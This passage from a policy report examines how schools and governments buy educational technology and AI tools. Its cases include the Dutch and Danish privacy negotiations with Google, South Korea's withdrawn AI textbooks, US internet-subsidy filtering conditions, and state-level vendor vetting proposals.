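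Google changed its terms that summer, and the municipalities kept their Chromebooks. The regulator also asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, how much an organization must know about its vendor's suppliers. The board advised in October 2024 that the organization should have the identity of every company in the chain readily available. A school using an AI tutor would therefore need to know which company provides the underlying model.

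### What gave the European buyers strength

Negotiating together got the Dutch schools a meeting with Google, but the size of the group doesn't explain the result, because SIVON and SURF represented much the same institutions throughout. In the first round of talks, Google resolved two risks in about nine months. Less than six weeks after the regulator's warning, it agreed to resolve the other eight.

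The regulator's deadline was probably the main reason Google settled. Google was also negotiating with the Dutch government at the time and wanted to keep selling to organizations across Europe under the same privacy law. But events in Denmark also suggest that pressure from regulators matters. A regulator's ban in one city drew attention to terms that other municipalities had been accepting, and Google changed those terms before a deadline that applied to 53 municipalities.

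A threat to leave seems to have mattered less, though some Dutch universities could make one. The University of Twente was already planning to switch to another provider, according to its *More information regarding the advice of the Dutch DPA*, and a survey reported by PONT Data&Privacy found that four institutions expected to stop using Workspace by the end of 2021. Most schools were in a much weaker position, because they would have had to replace their software over the summer after a year of online teaching. The regulator's warning made leaving a serious possibility for schools that would never have chosen to leave.

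Even a regulator has limited power once children depend on a product. Datatilsynet suspended its first ban after eight weeks. A deadline several months away, like the one it set in 2024, pressures the vendor without taking pupils' computers away in the first week of school.

American districts can copy the joint risk assessment and the single negotiating team. Copying the regulator is harder because European privacy law lets a national authority order a school to stop using a product, and FERPA has no practical equivalent. Districts could set their own deadline by agreeing to all stop using a product on a certain date unless the vendor changes its terms. Such a pact would give more bargaining power to the districts now resisting Google's condition on Search, but each would have to trust the others to keep it.

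Both European settlements concerned what Google does with data, so neither would necessarily keep a chatbot out of a classroom. One of the three purposes the Dutch accepted was developing and installing updates, including "new functionality" related to the services schools use. A buyer worried about AI would also need to bargain over new features.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea shows that a national buyer can also expose far more children to AI than local schools would have chosen to. The education ministry planned to introduce AI textbooks in mathematics, English and computer science from March 2025, starting with certain grades. The textbooks ran on tablets, adapted exercises to each pupil's answers and showed teachers which pupils were struggling. The ministry approved 76 textbooks in November 2024, which gave teachers only a few months to prepare.

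Parents and teachers objected to the haste, the extra screen time and the lack of evidence that pupils would learn more. The ministry then made the textbooks optional for the first year, and about a third of schools adopted them. Local officials still strongly influenced adoption. Nearly all schools in the city of Daegu took part, compared with fewer than one in ten in Sejong.

In August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly took away the programs' legal status as textbooks. Schools could still use them as supplementary material, but the number of schools using them fell by about half in the fall semester. The government had already spent roughly 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), and publishers had invested heavily in products that schools no longer had to consider.

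The ministry had reviewed the textbooks before approving them, but it made the mistake of deciding on national use before schools had tried the finished products. A one-classroom trial, like Sumner County's trial of Coursemojo, would have cost very little by comparison. The Dutch cooperatives avoided this risk because they negotiated terms for schools that wanted Google's software and didn't require anyone to use it.

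### Conditions on internet subsidies

Governments can also influence purchases through subsidies. The main American precedent is the Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in 2000. It applies to schools and libraries that receive certain federal money, chiefly discounts on internet service through a program called E-rate. To get these discounts, a school district must do four things:

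- adopt an internet safety policy after a public meeting
- filter images that are obscene, show child sexual abuse or are harmful to minors
- monitor what minors do online
- teach students about appropriate online behavior

The discounts range from 20% to 90%, with the largest going to the poorest districts. A district with a $50,000 annual internet bill and an 80% discount would lose $40,000 a year if it refused to filter. Few districts would give that up, so the condition works much like a law. In 2003, the Supreme Court upheld the filtering condition for public libraries in *United States v. American Library Association*.

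The act created a reliable market for filters without regulating the companies that make them. But districts certify their own compliance, and they can satisfy the act with software that blocks far too much. In 2012, a federal judge ordered the Camdenton district in Missouri to stop using a filter that blocked websites supporting gay and transgender people while allowing sites hostile to them.

Congress could attach a similar condition about AI, such as requiring districts that receive the discount to keep open-ended chatbots off for children under 13 unless the school board votes to allow them. Every large vendor would then have a strong reason to provide a reliable way to turn chatbots off, because thousands of its customers would need one to keep the discount. But the condition would bind only the districts. A vendor could refuse without breaking any rule, and the district would then have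 to give up either the product or the discount.

A condition also has to describe something a district can check. "Student-facing chatbots are off in kindergarten through sixth grade" would work because a technician can test it with a student account. If the condition were "AI is safe," every district would probably sign the form without changing anything.

### State lists and the Federation's proposals

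States can do some of this without Congress. State of Connecticut's *Student Data Privacy* directs schools to an online catalog of software whose makers have pledged to follow the state's privacy law and supplied documents to support the pledge. A technician can search the catalog in minutes, but a listing is only a vendor's promise. A rule in Victoria, Australia, gives an official list much more force by barring schools from buying software that failed an assessment.

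Much state guidance leaves the hard work of vetting AI products to districts. California's advises them to evaluate the products' terms of use thoroughly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Formal State AI Guidance Supplementary Document* (2025). This is good advice, but it is hard to follow without a lawyer. The Southern Regional Education Board, which serves 16 states, has published a checklist for buying AI, but districts still need staff to use it.

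Bellwether recommends that states negotiate master contracts with vendors they have vetted, or buy jointly with other states. A district could then order a product on terms a state lawyer had written, often at a lower price. Bellwether adds that federal efforts to override state AI laws exempt states' own procurement, so a state may have more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator.

The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed plan. Its 2026 memo makes six proposals:

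| Proposal | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Statewide purchasing rules | Districts would use a common checklist and standard contract clauses |
| Impact assessments | Districts would publish the risks of a high-risk system before buying it |
| Limits on predictive policing | Schools generally couldn't use software that predicts misconduct to justify discipline |
| Monitoring | Districts would report errors every year, and approval would expire after three years |
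| Technical help | The state would train staff and could run a list of approved vendors |
| Training for leaders | Superintendents would learn to question vendors' claims |

States could make technology funding depend on meeting these criteria. The proposed list of approved vendors would be optional, but a district that bought something else would have to complete a full independent review. A small district would almost always choose from the list, while Los Angeles could afford the review. The three-year expiry would also help with old software, because someone would have to justify keeping it.

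The plan is weaker on ordinary chatbots. It reserves the strictest checks for high-risk systems, such as software that influences discipline, grades or special education, or handles very sensitive data. A chatbot that helps a seventh grader with history homework might not count as high-risk, even if it also answers her questions about dieting. A state adopting the plan could fix this by treating any open-ended chatbot for children as high-risk.

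### The costs of acting together

Joint buying can take decisions away from the people who know a school best. Wallis raised this objection to Vermont's H.650, a bill under which the secretary of state would certify educational technology. One proposed criterion was whether a company had designed its product for education. Google Docs, which students use constantly for writing, might not meet it, and neither might the Corel software in his district's design classes. He also doubted that the secretary of state's office had the expertise to judge teaching materials. He proposed instead requiring every district to use the shared privacy agreements and to vet products locally.

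That division seems sensible for most products. Children in Vermont and Texas need the same protection against an AI company training on their essays, so districts have little reason to negotiate it separately. But whether a class needs an AI tutor depends on its teachers and students, and a state can set minimum terms without choosing the tutor.

Another risk is that shared terms will include only what most vendors will accept. Vendor representatives can hold up to two of the six seats on the committee that drafts each new version of the national agreement. Their involvement makes companies more likely to sign, but the agreement has no AI clause and gives districts less power to audit than California's does. A shared agreement should be a minimum that districts can improve on, but the rule that cuts off Exhibit E after local changes discourages them from doing so. The consortium could publish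 an optional AI clause that any district could add without losing Exhibit E.

Schools can act together without lowering their standards. The Dutch cooperatives won terms that individual schools had failed to get, even for schools that paid Google nothing. They negotiated from a detailed list of faults, and an outside authority agreed with them. The consortium's agreement, by contrast, starts from terms that vendors can accept.

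What buyers share can help or hurt small vendors. A single privacy agreement helps them, because a company with five employees can't negotiate thousands of different contracts, but a certification system can hurt them. Vermont's bill would have charged vendors only $100 a year to register, but preparing the evidence would cost much more, and Wallis warned that smaller companies might stop serving such a small state. If ten states each required a different set of documents, only large companies could comfortably comply.

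The Federation suggests that states help small vendors with templates and workshops. States could also accept one another's reviews, so that a company would need to prove its security only once. Neither measure would pay for an independent trial of whether students learn, so states that want such trials from small companies will probably have to fund some of them.
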